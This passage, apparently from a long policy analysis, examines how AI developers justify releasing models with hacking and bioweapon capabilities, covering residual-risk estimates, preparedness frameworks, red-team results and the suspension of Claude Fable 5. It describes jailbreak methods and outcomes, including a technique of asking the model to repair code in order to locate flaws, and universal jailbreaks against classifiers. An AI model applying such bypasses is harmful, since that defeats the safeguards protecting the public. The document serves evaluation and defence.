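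Anthropic has since redefined the threshold, which used to apply to models that could "significantly help" such teams. Under the July version of its policy, a model must be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, so that a well-funded team could complete the whole project without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. In August the company said its models might give significant uplift but didn't meet the new definition. Mowshowitz objects that the new wording covers only one way a model could be dangerous, because a team that already had its specialist could still benefit greatly from a model that made the work faster or more reliable.

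In the August report, Anthropic also roughly estimates the chance that a given group attempts to develop such a weapon at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5–20% per decade. The product of these is between one in 200,000 and one in 500 for each group. With ten such groups, the range becomes one in 20,000 to one in 50 per decade, which matches the overall figures Mowshowitz quotes in his discussion of the estimates.

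Mowshowitz thinks these estimates are too low, and points out that the factors affect each other. Groups are more likely to try if they expect to succeed, and AI could make success more likely. If a model doubled the chance of success and this doubled the number of attempts, the risk would quadruple. Multiplying fixed ranges misses that effect. Even the one-in-50 figure is large for an event that could be worse than COVID-19, so "low" in this category shouldn't be read as negligible.

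In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed this higher threshold for novel weapons. Mowshowitz, writing that month in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that the tests would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand. Anthropic had already treated Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching the lower threshold for known weapons, according to that model's September *System Card*. These judgements about ability don't replace the August rating of the risk that remains after safeguards, which still appears to be "low" for known weapons.

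## How OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI justify release

Anthropic describes the risk that remains after safeguards in words such as "low". OpenAI used to publish a score for it, but stopped in 2025 and now decides for each release whether its safeguards are good enough. Google DeepMind takes a similar approach. xAI instead limits how many dangerous questions a model may answer, which is easier to check but shows much less about what an attacker could do.

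### OpenAI's 2023 scorecard

In its first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) tracked four kinds of catastrophic risk: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and a model's ability to act on its own. For each risk, staff scored a model before and after mitigation, on a scale of low, medium, high and critical. OpenAI would release a model only if every score after mitigation was medium or lower, and would continue developing it only if all of those scores were high or lower.

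If a model scored high in biology before mitigation and medium afterwards, OpenAI could release it, and anyone reading the scorecard could see that the release depended on safeguards. Bowen and colleagues later asked every company to publish something close to this.

OpenAI used the same scale to rate a model's capabilities and the risk that remained after safeguards were added. The levels described what a model would enable someone to do, but a model that refuses a request still has the ability to fulfil it. A rating of "medium after mitigation" therefore applied only to people who couldn't get past the safeguards, and anyone with a good jailbreak would have the high-risk model. The rating also didn't show how hard such a jailbreak was to find.

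### What replaced it

OpenAI dropped the scorecard in April 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced a Capabilities Report on what the model can do and a separate Safeguards Report on how well the protections work. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. The framework now has only two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bars the company from releasing a model with High capability until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model with Critical capability also needs safeguards during development.

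This is a clearer way to think about the problem because refusals no longer lower a model's official level, and the safeguards need their own evidence. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the time, also describes the new structure as more sensible. But it criticizes OpenAI for not specifying how confident it must be in its safeguards, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

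OpenAI's revision changed less than Fortune's (2025) report suggests. Fortune described it as a loosening because OpenAI had previously promised to release nothing above medium risk and would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable protections. But the old rule already allowed OpenAI to release a model that was high risk before mitigation if safeguards brought it down to medium. The revision dropped the requirement to rate the safeguarded model on a published scale. OpenAI also stopped reporting when a model moved from low to medium, and it now handles persuasion through its terms of service and monitoring.

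OpenAI still based its big 2026 releases on the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. That May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit Californian and European law, but called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation". In August, the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The plans in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mostly concern models that act without permission during training and testing, so they may not change how the company judges jailbreaks.

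In July 2025, ChatGPT agent became the first product that OpenAI treated as High capability in biology, and GPT-5 followed in August. OpenAI had to justify releasing both on the strength of their safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute began attacking prototypes of those safeguards in May, and OpenAI says the two teams met roughly weekly to discuss the results.

### GPT-5.6, a High-capability model

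The July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 is the best published example of OpenAI's reasoning, because attackers succeeded and OpenAI still released the models. OpenAI treated all three models in the family as High in both biology and hacking.

In biology, the company relied on four tests of laboratory problem-solving. Most of the thresholds roughly match the score of an 80th-percentile expert. The table includes GPT-6 Astra, released two months later, for comparison.

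| Test | Threshold | Best GPT-5.6 score | Astra, as scored | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.5% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 43.5% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 84.1% (refusals counted as correct) | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.0% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The models in these tests still had their refusal training, so the tests weren't fully unsafeguarded. OpenAI corrects for this by counting refusals as correct answers, which gives an upper limit on ability. On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra refused so often that its uncorrected score fell well below the threshold, and a developer who didn't account for refusals would have concluded that it knew less than experts do.

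SecureBio also tested a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three models, without its usual refusals. It concluded that Sol could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience, though the model's judgement was still limited.

A model is rated High in hacking if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful security holes. Sol solved 96.7% of a set of hard hacking puzzles and completed the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step network attack in seven of ten attempts.

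OpenAI then argued that Sol was not Critical, a level for models that can attack well-protected systems without human help. Its staff ran Sol for days on widely used, hardened software, including browsers. Sol found promising flaws and partly exploited some of them, but never produced a complete working attack. It was especially poor at judging which flaws deserved more work.

### How the safeguards did under attack

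GPT-5.6 has the usual refusal training, classifiers and account bans. Sol and the mid-sized model, Terra, also have classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity as it writes. If the classifiers detect signs of danger, the system stops sending text to the user while another model checks the answer.

The monitoring system caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology cases in OpenAI's evaluation and 80.6% of the hacking cases. OpenAI chose difficult examples, so the system may catch a larger share in ordinary traffic. Still, an attacker could exploit a system that misses nearly one in five hacking cases.

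OpenAI also describes what happened to the best universal jailbreak from its 700,000 GPU-hours of automated searches. The researchers tried it on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks in which a model makes hundreds of tool calls. The results were as follows:

| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, nothing blocked | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, nothing blocked | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, with the safeguards at the time | 10.0% |
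| Jailbreak, after further repairs | 0% |

Sol lost almost none of its ability when jailbroken, which is more evidence against relying on a "jailbreak tax", the loss of ability that jailbreaking can cause. The safeguards provided nearly all the protection, and they worked well even before the repairs. But the final 0% applies to one attack that OpenAI already knew about and had specifically tried to stop.

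People found more jailbreaks, including universal jailbreaks for hacking that the UK AI Security Institute developed in every round of testing. The institute expected more testing to reveal others, but OpenAI fixed the ones it had been told about and released the model.

The company determined "that these safeguards are sufficient for these models to be generally available". The full Safeguards Report behind this decision is private because it contains details that could help attackers.

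The public evidence doesn't quite support that conclusion. OpenAI reasons that serious hacking takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges, so an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each one would have to spend rapidly increasing time and effort. That is sensible, but some of the institute's jailbreaks kept working through long tasks, which this reasoning was meant to rule out. OpenAI also doesn't specify how much time and effort a jailbreak should take.

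OpenAI's stronger argument for releasing Sol is that the model couldn't complete attacks on hardened targets. Someone who jailbroke it could still threaten a small company with weak security, but would have a much harder time attacking a bank. The decision to release it was therefore defensible, though it relied more on the model's limits than the word "safeguards" suggests.

### Astra, where those limits were gone

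Less than a month later, OpenAI could no longer make that argument about its next model, Astra. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability, and by September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold.

The most persuasive evidence came from tests in which experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. OpenAI reports that Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. The experts then realized that this copy lacked some of the browser's normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took 12 more hours. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account in no more than 12 hours.

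OpenAI kept Astra's biology rating at High. For three of the four new tests of Critical ability, it gave results for a helpful-only version as well as the ordinary one, and both fell short of every threshold. The helpful-only version's low scores are much better evidence of inability than low scores from a model that might be refusing. The thresholds are less well supported. OpenAI set them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admits that choosing them was difficult.

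Because Astra can attack hardened systems, its release depends on safeguards more than GPT-5.6's did. SecureBio found that Astra's safeguarded version refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, while allowing 95.3% of harmless ones. OpenAI counted 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of its automated search for new jailbreaks, but that figure excludes the computing used by the attacking models, so it can't be compared with the 700,000 hours for GPT-5.6.

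Astra's safeguards also depend on who is using it. OpenAI loosens them for vetted security professionals under a programme called Daybreak Blue. Astra completes 2.4% of ordinary users' requests to build a demonstration exploit, and 92% of such requests from people in the programme. An attacker who took over one of those accounts would hardly need a jailbreak for this kind of work, and testing how well ordinary users can jailbreak Astra doesn't measure that risk. OpenAI does require individual members to use stronger account security, and the programme still blocks many other requests.

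On 1 September, two days before the release, OpenAI wrote that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". The wording is almost the same as for a High model, although a failure could now do far more damage. Astra did clearly better under attack than GPT-5.6. Four private teams found no qualifying jailbreak, but this is weaker evidence without a published test by the UK institute, which had beaten GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round.

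### Google DeepMind

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also begins with a model's capabilities. It defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could contribute to severe harm without added protections. When a model reaches one of these levels, staff must prepare a safety case showing that they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and the company reviews it before an external launch. If a model is below every level, its lack of capability is enough to justify release.

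Google justified releasing Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 by the model's lack of ability, reporting that it had reached none of the critical levels. This kind of argument depends on thorough elicitation, and the Google commitment that METR reviewed didn't mention refusals. If a model refuses as often as Astra did on the tacit-knowledge test and the company doesn't correct for it, the refusals could keep the model's score below a critical level, and the company wouldn't have to write a safety case.

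The most useful public figures on attacks against Gemini come from outsiders, FAR.AI and Gray Swan, and both found it easier to break than OpenAI's models of the time. These results are consistent with a claim that Gemini isn't capable enough to be dangerous, because a jailbreak can't extract knowledge a model doesn't have, but they would be a serious problem for a safety case that relied on its safeguards. As Gemini improves, Google will need much stronger defences in chemistry and hacking than FAR.AI found in July. Otherwise, Gemini will reach a critical level with safeguards that people already know how to break.

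### xAI

xAI's main release condition for biology and chemistry concerns refusal. Under the policy that METR reviewed in December 2025, a model must answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions. This has the advantage of being a number that anyone with the questions could check, while OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" has no number at all.

The answer rate is a poor measure of risk, though, because it doesn't show whether the model refused or didn't know the answer. Even a 5% rate matters if someone can keep rewording the question.

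FAR.AI's July test shows that a model can meet such a limit and still be vulnerable to jailbreaks. Grok 4.5 answered 4.2% of the plain requests, which would have passed a 5% limit, yet most of the expert-built attacks were universal in at least one domain. FAR.AI used different requests from xAI's, and they covered more subjects. Grok's biology filters held up well, but its chemistry safeguards didn't, and chemistry is one of the two subjects the limit covers.

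xAI has published some attacked results of its own. Its model card for Grok 4, in August 2025, gave answer rates with jailbreak prompts as well as without them, and both were close to zero. Grok 4.5 is a different model, so FAR.AI's findings don't prove those figures wrong. The likelier explanation is that a handful of fixed jailbreaks is a much easier test than 1,500 combinations. A limit on the answer rate would mean more if xAI applied it to the worst result from a serious attack.

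### Three arguments and what would defeat them

Companies combine three arguments when they defend a release. Each one needs different evidence and fails in a different way.

| Argument | Example | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model isn't capable enough | OpenAI on GPT-5.6 and Critical hacking | Someone gets the model to do the dangerous task, perhaps with better tools or more training |
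| The safeguards are strong enough | OpenAI on Astra, and Anthropic on known biological weapons | An affordable jailbreak that lasts for a whole project, or a route to the model that bypasses the safeguards |
| The model adds little to existing risk | OpenAI on its open-weight model gpt-oss | The model succeeds where the alternatives fail, or the alternatives are harder to use than the company assumed |

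Lack of ability is the most reassuring of the three while it lasts, because it holds even if someone steals the model, and it is the only one that a jailbreak doesn't affect. But testers can't prove that a model lacks an ability, only that they failed to draw it out. Irregular, an AI security company, got Sol to solve 19 of 197 realistic hacking challenges in tests reported in July and 34 of 226 in tests reported in September. The set of challenges had changed, so the rise from 10% to 15% may not reflect better elicitation, but it is still a good reason to leave a margin for error.

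The argument also soon stops holding as a company releases new models. On another OpenAI test, of breaking out of restricted software environments, Sol beat one of 22 targets and Astra beat ten. Any developer that releases a model because it is slightly too weak to be dangerous should already be working on safeguards for its successor.

A safeguards argument can fail as soon as someone posts a jailbreak, but the developer can often fix the problem. Tests can support the argument only if the testers try to jailbreak the model, they are at least as skilled as the likely attackers, and the developer reports how long they spent. A jailbreak defeats the argument only if it takes little enough effort, works for long enough and leaves the model useful enough to change what attackers can achieve. GPT-5.6 came close to that point in hacking, and OpenAI was left hoping that real attackers would take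 longer and that it would catch them.

The argument that a release adds little risk is the easiest to abuse. A model may well add little risk when a similar one is already available, and withholding it would then protect few people. But OpenAI's framework goes further by applying this reasoning to its own safeguards. According to Fortune, OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar. If it adjusted its safeguards, OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall danger, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

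Those conditions are worth having, particularly the public announcement, but they still let companies use each other's decisions to justify weaker safeguards. If one weakens its safeguards a little because a rival has, the rival can later do the same, and neither has to defend the total risk. A fixed baseline, like the one Anthropic used in 2025, would avoid this.

### Turning red-team hours into a risk estimate

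OpenAI's public summaries don't connect the hours that red-teamers spent to an amount of risk. The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues is a template for doing that. Its imaginary developer goes through roughly these steps:

1. Test what the model could do for an attacker without safeguards.
2. Pay red-teamers to act as attackers and get a realistic set of harmful requests answered, including finding ways around account bans.
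3. Record how much time the safeguards add to a project.
4. Use that delay to estimate how many attackers would give up or fail.
5. Compare the resulting risk with a limit set in advance, and repeat the calculation whenever someone finds a new jailbreak.

An invented example shows how much a delay can achieve. Suppose 100 people a year try to build a weapon, and 50 would give up after a month, 30 after three months and 20 after a year. The percentages below are their chances of success. The last column assumes that safeguards delay each person by one month.

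| Time before giving up | People | No model | Model without safeguards | Model with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 50 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Three months | 30 | 1% | 4% | 2.5% |
| One year | 20 | 4% | 10% | 9.5% |
| **Expected successes** | **100** | **1.1** | **3.7** | **2.65** |

Safeguards reduce the number of successful attacks the model adds each year by 40%, from 2.6 to 1.55. Nearly all of this reduction comes from less patient attackers. Among those willing to spend a year, the number of added attacks falls only from 1.2 to 1.1.

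Red-teaming directly measures only one of these numbers, the delay. Trials in which people plan or carry out harmless versions of the task can help estimate the chances of success. Experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the damage and the attackers' patience largely by judgement, because there have been too few attacks to estimate these from data. Doubling the assumed number of attackers would therefore double the estimated risk, even with no new evidence about the safeguards.

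The red-teamers also need to resemble the attackers. Professionals with inside access make the safeguards look weaker than they are, while beginners paid by the hour may make them look stronger by giving up sooner than a fanatic would. A developer could have both groups test the safeguards and publish the range of results.

Even with such rough inputs, the template is useful because it shows what must be true for a release to be safe. If the safeguards in the example delayed everyone by a day instead of a month, the model would add nearly as many attacks as it does with no safeguards. The UK institute broke GPT-5.6's safeguards in hours, so they would provide almost no protection if real attackers could work as fast. To justify the release by this method, OpenAI would have to show that ordinary attackers need weeks, or that it would ban most of them before they finished.

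## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the severity scales that followed

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 even though a government team had broken its hacking safeguards in every round of testing. A month earlier, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was taken offline for nearly three weeks over a report of a much narrower jailbreak. The outcomes differed partly because companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic drafted a severity scale after the suspension, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed one in November.

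### One model, released in two forms

On 9 June Anthropic released a single model under two names. According to Anthropic's launch post, Mythos 5 went to members of Project Glasswing, a group of vetted organisations that defend important software, with its hacking safeguards lifted. Fable 5 went to everyone else. Its classifiers screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing model. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, then the company's next most capable model, and the app tells the user.

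Because there were two versions, it was natural to test ability and safeguards separately, as Bowen and colleagues had wanted. In the system card, Anthropic measured hacking ability on Mythos 5 with the safeguards off. Opus 4.8 is the useful comparison, because Fable 5 users get that model when a request is blocked.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Building a working exploit for a flaw in the Firefox browser | 88.4% | 8.8% |
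| Stages of exploitation completed on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78% | 40% |
| Causing a memory-safety crash in open-source software, with no hints | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| Reproducing a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

Opus 4.8 was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at reproducing known flaws, but Mythos 5 turned Firefox flaws into working exploits ten times as often, in a test that left out some of the browser's normal protections. The classifiers therefore mainly have to block help with exploiting flaws and, to a lesser extent, with finding them.

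Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower of its two risk tiers for hacking, which covers models that give real technical help but still need people to run large operations. In biology, it treated the model as able to help novices make known weapons. It judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold for novel weapons, but found this much less clear than for earlier models. In one exercise, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams with a generalist biologist beat all three teams with a specialist.

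Anthropic tested the safeguards on Fable 5 or a close stand-in. It concluded that Fable 5 gives no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8, because the classifiers fired consistently across the capability tests. In the Chrome test, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. The testing was done without jailbreaks, so the conclusion doesn't cover people who use them.

Anthropic also tested its models under attack. Its automated attacker, which could rewind the conversation whenever the classifiers blocked it, completed 5% of a set of simple hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7. In the 1,000-hour bug bounty that found no universal jailbreak, participants made about 100,000 attempts, but their target was Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. The private bounty on Fable 5 received only 2,000 submissions, none successful. Participants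 had no API access, so they couldn't use highly automated attacks.

The system card, available on release day, also disclosed some narrow jailbreaks that had succeeded. The company Trajectory Labs got Opus 4.8, running behind safeguards similar to Fable's, to exploit a Firefox flaw after spending five days adapting an attack it had built for an earlier version. The UK AI Security Institute got answers to single hacking questions within hours.

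### The safety margin and its cost

A classifier needs a cutoff between clearly harmless requests and clearly dangerous ones. Anthropic deliberately sets it near the harmless end, so only requests that look very clearly safe get through. Anthropic calls the probably harmless requests it blocks the "safety margin", and it made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A wide margin catches more of the dangerous requests that the classifier would otherwise misjudge. It also protects against weak jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that only slightly moves the line between blocked and allowed requests lets through only requests that Anthropic considered probably harmless.

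Stricter blocking mostly affects ordinary users, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million requests include 100 dangerous ones. A loose setting blocks 90 of the dangerous requests and 0.5% of the harmless ones, or about 5,000. A strict setting blocks 99 of the dangerous requests and 3% of the harmless ones, or about 30,000. The strict setting therefore blocks nine more dangerous requests and about 25,000 more harmless ones.

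Anthropic said at launch that the classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. An answer from Opus 4.8 is also much better than a refusal, which makes a wide margin easier to tolerate. Developers who use the API have their requests blocked unless they set up the switch to another model.

The margin was widest in biology, where Fable 5 launched with almost all questions blocked. On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained classifier that, in the company's tests, cut the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85%. The change mostly helps people asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork. Fable 5 still sends questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, so professional biologists can't use it for drug development.

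Anthropic says the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. Its choice seems reasonable, since most users never ask about biology. It is harder to tell whether the August change weakened the protection. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but published no rate. The improvement comes partly from better judgement about which questions are harmless and partly from a narrower margin, which makes a weak jailbreak more likely to succeed. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which found that Fable 5's safeguards held, came out nine days before the change, so it describes the stricter version.

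### From Amazon's report to the export order

Within days of the release, researchers at Amazon found a way past the hacking classifiers. In *‘Fix this code’*, Kahn (2026) reported for Fortune that Fable 5 would refuse to review code for security problems but agree to repair it. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the repairs to learn where the flaws were. Anthropic later confirmed that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

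Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and others at the company contacted US officials on the night of Thursday 11 June and again on Friday. That timing comes from Axios, as summarised in AInauten's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, which also says Anthropic got a 90-minute warning. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*.

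The export control barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Under US rules, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology counts as an export even if that person is in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 pm it had switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

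Anthropic then spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. On 26 June, officials allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier trained to recognise Amazon's technique.

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Like the 0% OpenAI reported after repairing GPT-5.6, this figure applies to one known attack, and a patient attacker could still get through by retrying. Anthropic adds that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, which matters more than the block rate. It also admits that the new classifier blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than the old one.

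CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong". If that summary is fair, government experts thought well of the safeguards that were in place when the government acted.

### The government's concern

The government doesn't seem to have published a technical explanation. Anthropic says that the order cited national security authorities without giving details, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The rest comes from press reports. According to one, quoted in Feedbagel's *Amazon alert leads White House to force takedown of Anthropic's Fable 5*, Amazon had told officials it could reach parts of Mythos that "pose a national security threat". Terrence O'Brien's *Amazon security research on Anthropic's Fable 5 prompted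 White House export restrictions* summarises a Wall Street Journal report in milder terms, saying that Fable 5 would supply information useful for cyberattacks.

There is a reasonable case for acting on such a warning. The underlying model, Mythos 5, could build working browser exploits in most attempts, and until that week Anthropic had let only vetted partners use a model of this class. A large technology company with its own security researchers was reporting that the safeguards limiting the public's use of that model could be bypassed. Officials couldn't know in one day how much the bypass exposed. If it had exposed everything Mythos 5 could do, each day of delay would have given attackers more time to use it.

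The order was a poor match for this concern. A bypass of Fable 5's classifiers was no reason to take Mythos 5 away from vetted partners, who already had the hacking abilities without a bypass. The order also restricted people by citizenship, so as written, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5. It addressed the reported danger only because Anthropic couldn't comply without switching the model off for everyone.

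Senator Mark Warner also questioned the motive for the order. CyberScoop quoted him as saying the administration had made "no secret of its hostility toward Anthropic" and asking whether its security concerns were objective. Kahn cites an unnamed source in Axios who claimed that Anthropic had made matters worse by asking Katie Moussouris to review Amazon's findings, because the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat". If this single anonymous account is accurate, the technical evidence wasn't the only influence on the decision, though that wouldn't show that officials thought the jailbreak was harmless.

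Amazon's reasoning is the least well documented. Amazon had not commented when O'Brien wrote, and Kahn couldn't establish why it had tested Fable 5 or when it first told Anthropic. AInauten points out that Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, which makes its role hard to separate from business and politics. Amazon later helped Anthropic review the report and joined the work on a severity scale. This is consistent with Amazon having reported the problem in good faith, but it doesn't show how serious Amazon thought the problem was.

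### The case that the bypass was harmless

Anthropic replied on the day of the order that the technique had found only a few simple, known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. By 30 June it had tested this more systematically. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year, could write the same exploit demonstration.

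Anthropic also objected to the precedent, arguing that if a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, no company could release anything. The UK AI Security Institute's findings support this, since its testers had found even universal jailbreaks in every system they attacked up to the end of 2025. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear technical grounds.

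Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and has held two government advisory roles, went further and told The Atlantic that the model was "working as intended" (quoted in Willison, 2026). People who defend software need an AI that can repair code, explain the repair and test it, and in her view a model that does this hasn't escaped its safeguards. Anthropic had asked for her opinion, so she wasn't a fully independent reviewer, although she said the company wasn't paying her.

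Moussouris also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the problem and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She was partly right. Anthropic blocked the technique within about two weeks, but the new classifier interferes with more ordinary programming than before. After the models returned, she complained in a post on the Luta Security site of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

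About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that Mythos-class models are good at finding flaws and turning them into attacks but "are not uniquely good at these tasks". Anthropic's tests give some support to the claim about finding flaws, but the claim about attacks is much harder to accept, because Mythos 5 built a working Firefox exploit in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. If the signatories were right about the whole class, there would be little reason for Fable 5 to have hacking classifiers.

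The security writer Bruce Schneier was more critical of the safeguards. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, Schneier (2026) wrote in two sentences that Fable 5 was supposed to have guardrails against creating cyberattacks and that someone had bypassed them within days. He didn't discuss what the jailbreak had unlocked. Readers linked the post to a public jailbreak by Pliny, the independent jailbreaker, not to Amazon's report. One reader doubted that the jailbreak meant much, since few people have Pliny's skill. At the end of June, Anthropic maintained that every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 was minor and none was universal.

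### What counts as a failed safeguard?

Schneier judges a safeguard by whether someone got past it, while Anthropic judges it by whether that person gained anything they couldn't have got elsewhere. These are separate factors in the simple product for residual risk. Amazon's technique raised the chance of obtaining a working jailbreak to nearly 100% for one kind of request. But if the jailbroken model only finds flaws that an unrestricted model would also find, the added chance of a successful attack is about zero, and so is the product. By that reasoning, the suspension prevented almost no harm from the technique as Amazon demonstrated it.

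However, the demonstration may not show everything the technique could do. Amazon's researchers used code with known flaws. Other models found the same flaws, which shows that they were easy to find, but doesn't show what Fable 5 would have found in harder code with the same technique. In the test with no hints, Mythos 5 crashed 80.0% of about 830 targets and Opus 4.8 crashed 61.5%, a difference of roughly 150 targets. If the technique had unlocked Mythos 5's full ability, attackers would have gained something new.

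Someone could settle this by running the technique on code whose flaws weaker models miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the comparisons it has described publicly all use the flaws in Amazon's report. It may have done more in private with the government.

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a detailed list of what its hacking classifiers should block, which shows why the case was so awkward. The list has four categories:

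| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, stealing data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, block a large share as a safety margin |
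| Benign | Debugging, fixing simple or already identified flaws | Allow |

A request to repair code could belong to any of the last three categories, depending on how well hidden the flaw is and whether anyone already knows about it. The user may not know either of these things, and the classifier may be unable to detect them until the model has done the work. The strongest form of Moussouris's point is that no rule about wording can separate safe requests from risky ones if the difference lies in the code.

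By the same list, Fable 5's safeguards did fail in one respect, because the model wrote a demonstration exploit and exploit development is in a category that Anthropic means to block. Nobody was worse off, since even Haiku 4.5 could have written it. But a developer should still want to know why the classifiers missed it, because the next miss could involve a flaw that only Mythos 5 can exploit.

Both sides had a point. The bypass was a real fault in the safeguards, but the public evidence suggests that it gave attackers almost no help. A short pause while experts tested the technique on harder code would have been defensible. It is much harder to justify cutting off hundreds of millions of users for nearly three weeks, especially when the system card had included a better-documented jailbreak by Trajectory Labs since the day of release.

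### Anthropic's draft severity scale

Anthropic announced on 30 June that it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a shared way to score jailbreaks. Soon afterwards it published the draft, called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Its levels are 0 (none, or "Informational"), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical). An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores to get its level.

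| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | Experts work significantly faster, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target or attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
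| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public |

Capability gain, the first axis, concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization, the third, concerns expertise in handling language models. A jailbreak that takes a prompting specialist a week to operate but then lets the model write attacks no human could write would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. The capability gain score is also lower when only a few of the model's many results work, because the attacker still needs expert judgement to pick out the good ones.

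Anthropic wants each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If each level were five times as serious as the last, a critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a low one. This helps explain why Anthropic adds the scores. When each point stands for a fixed multiple, adding points is the same as multiplying the quantities behind them, so the scale resembles the product used earlier for residual risk. Anthropic says only that the scale is "logarithmic in spirit", and nobody has measured what multiple a point stands for.

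A drawback of adding the scores is that a zero on one factor doesn't make the total zero, as it would if they were multiplied. Anthropic handles this with a special rule. If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is level 0, however broad, easy or public it is.

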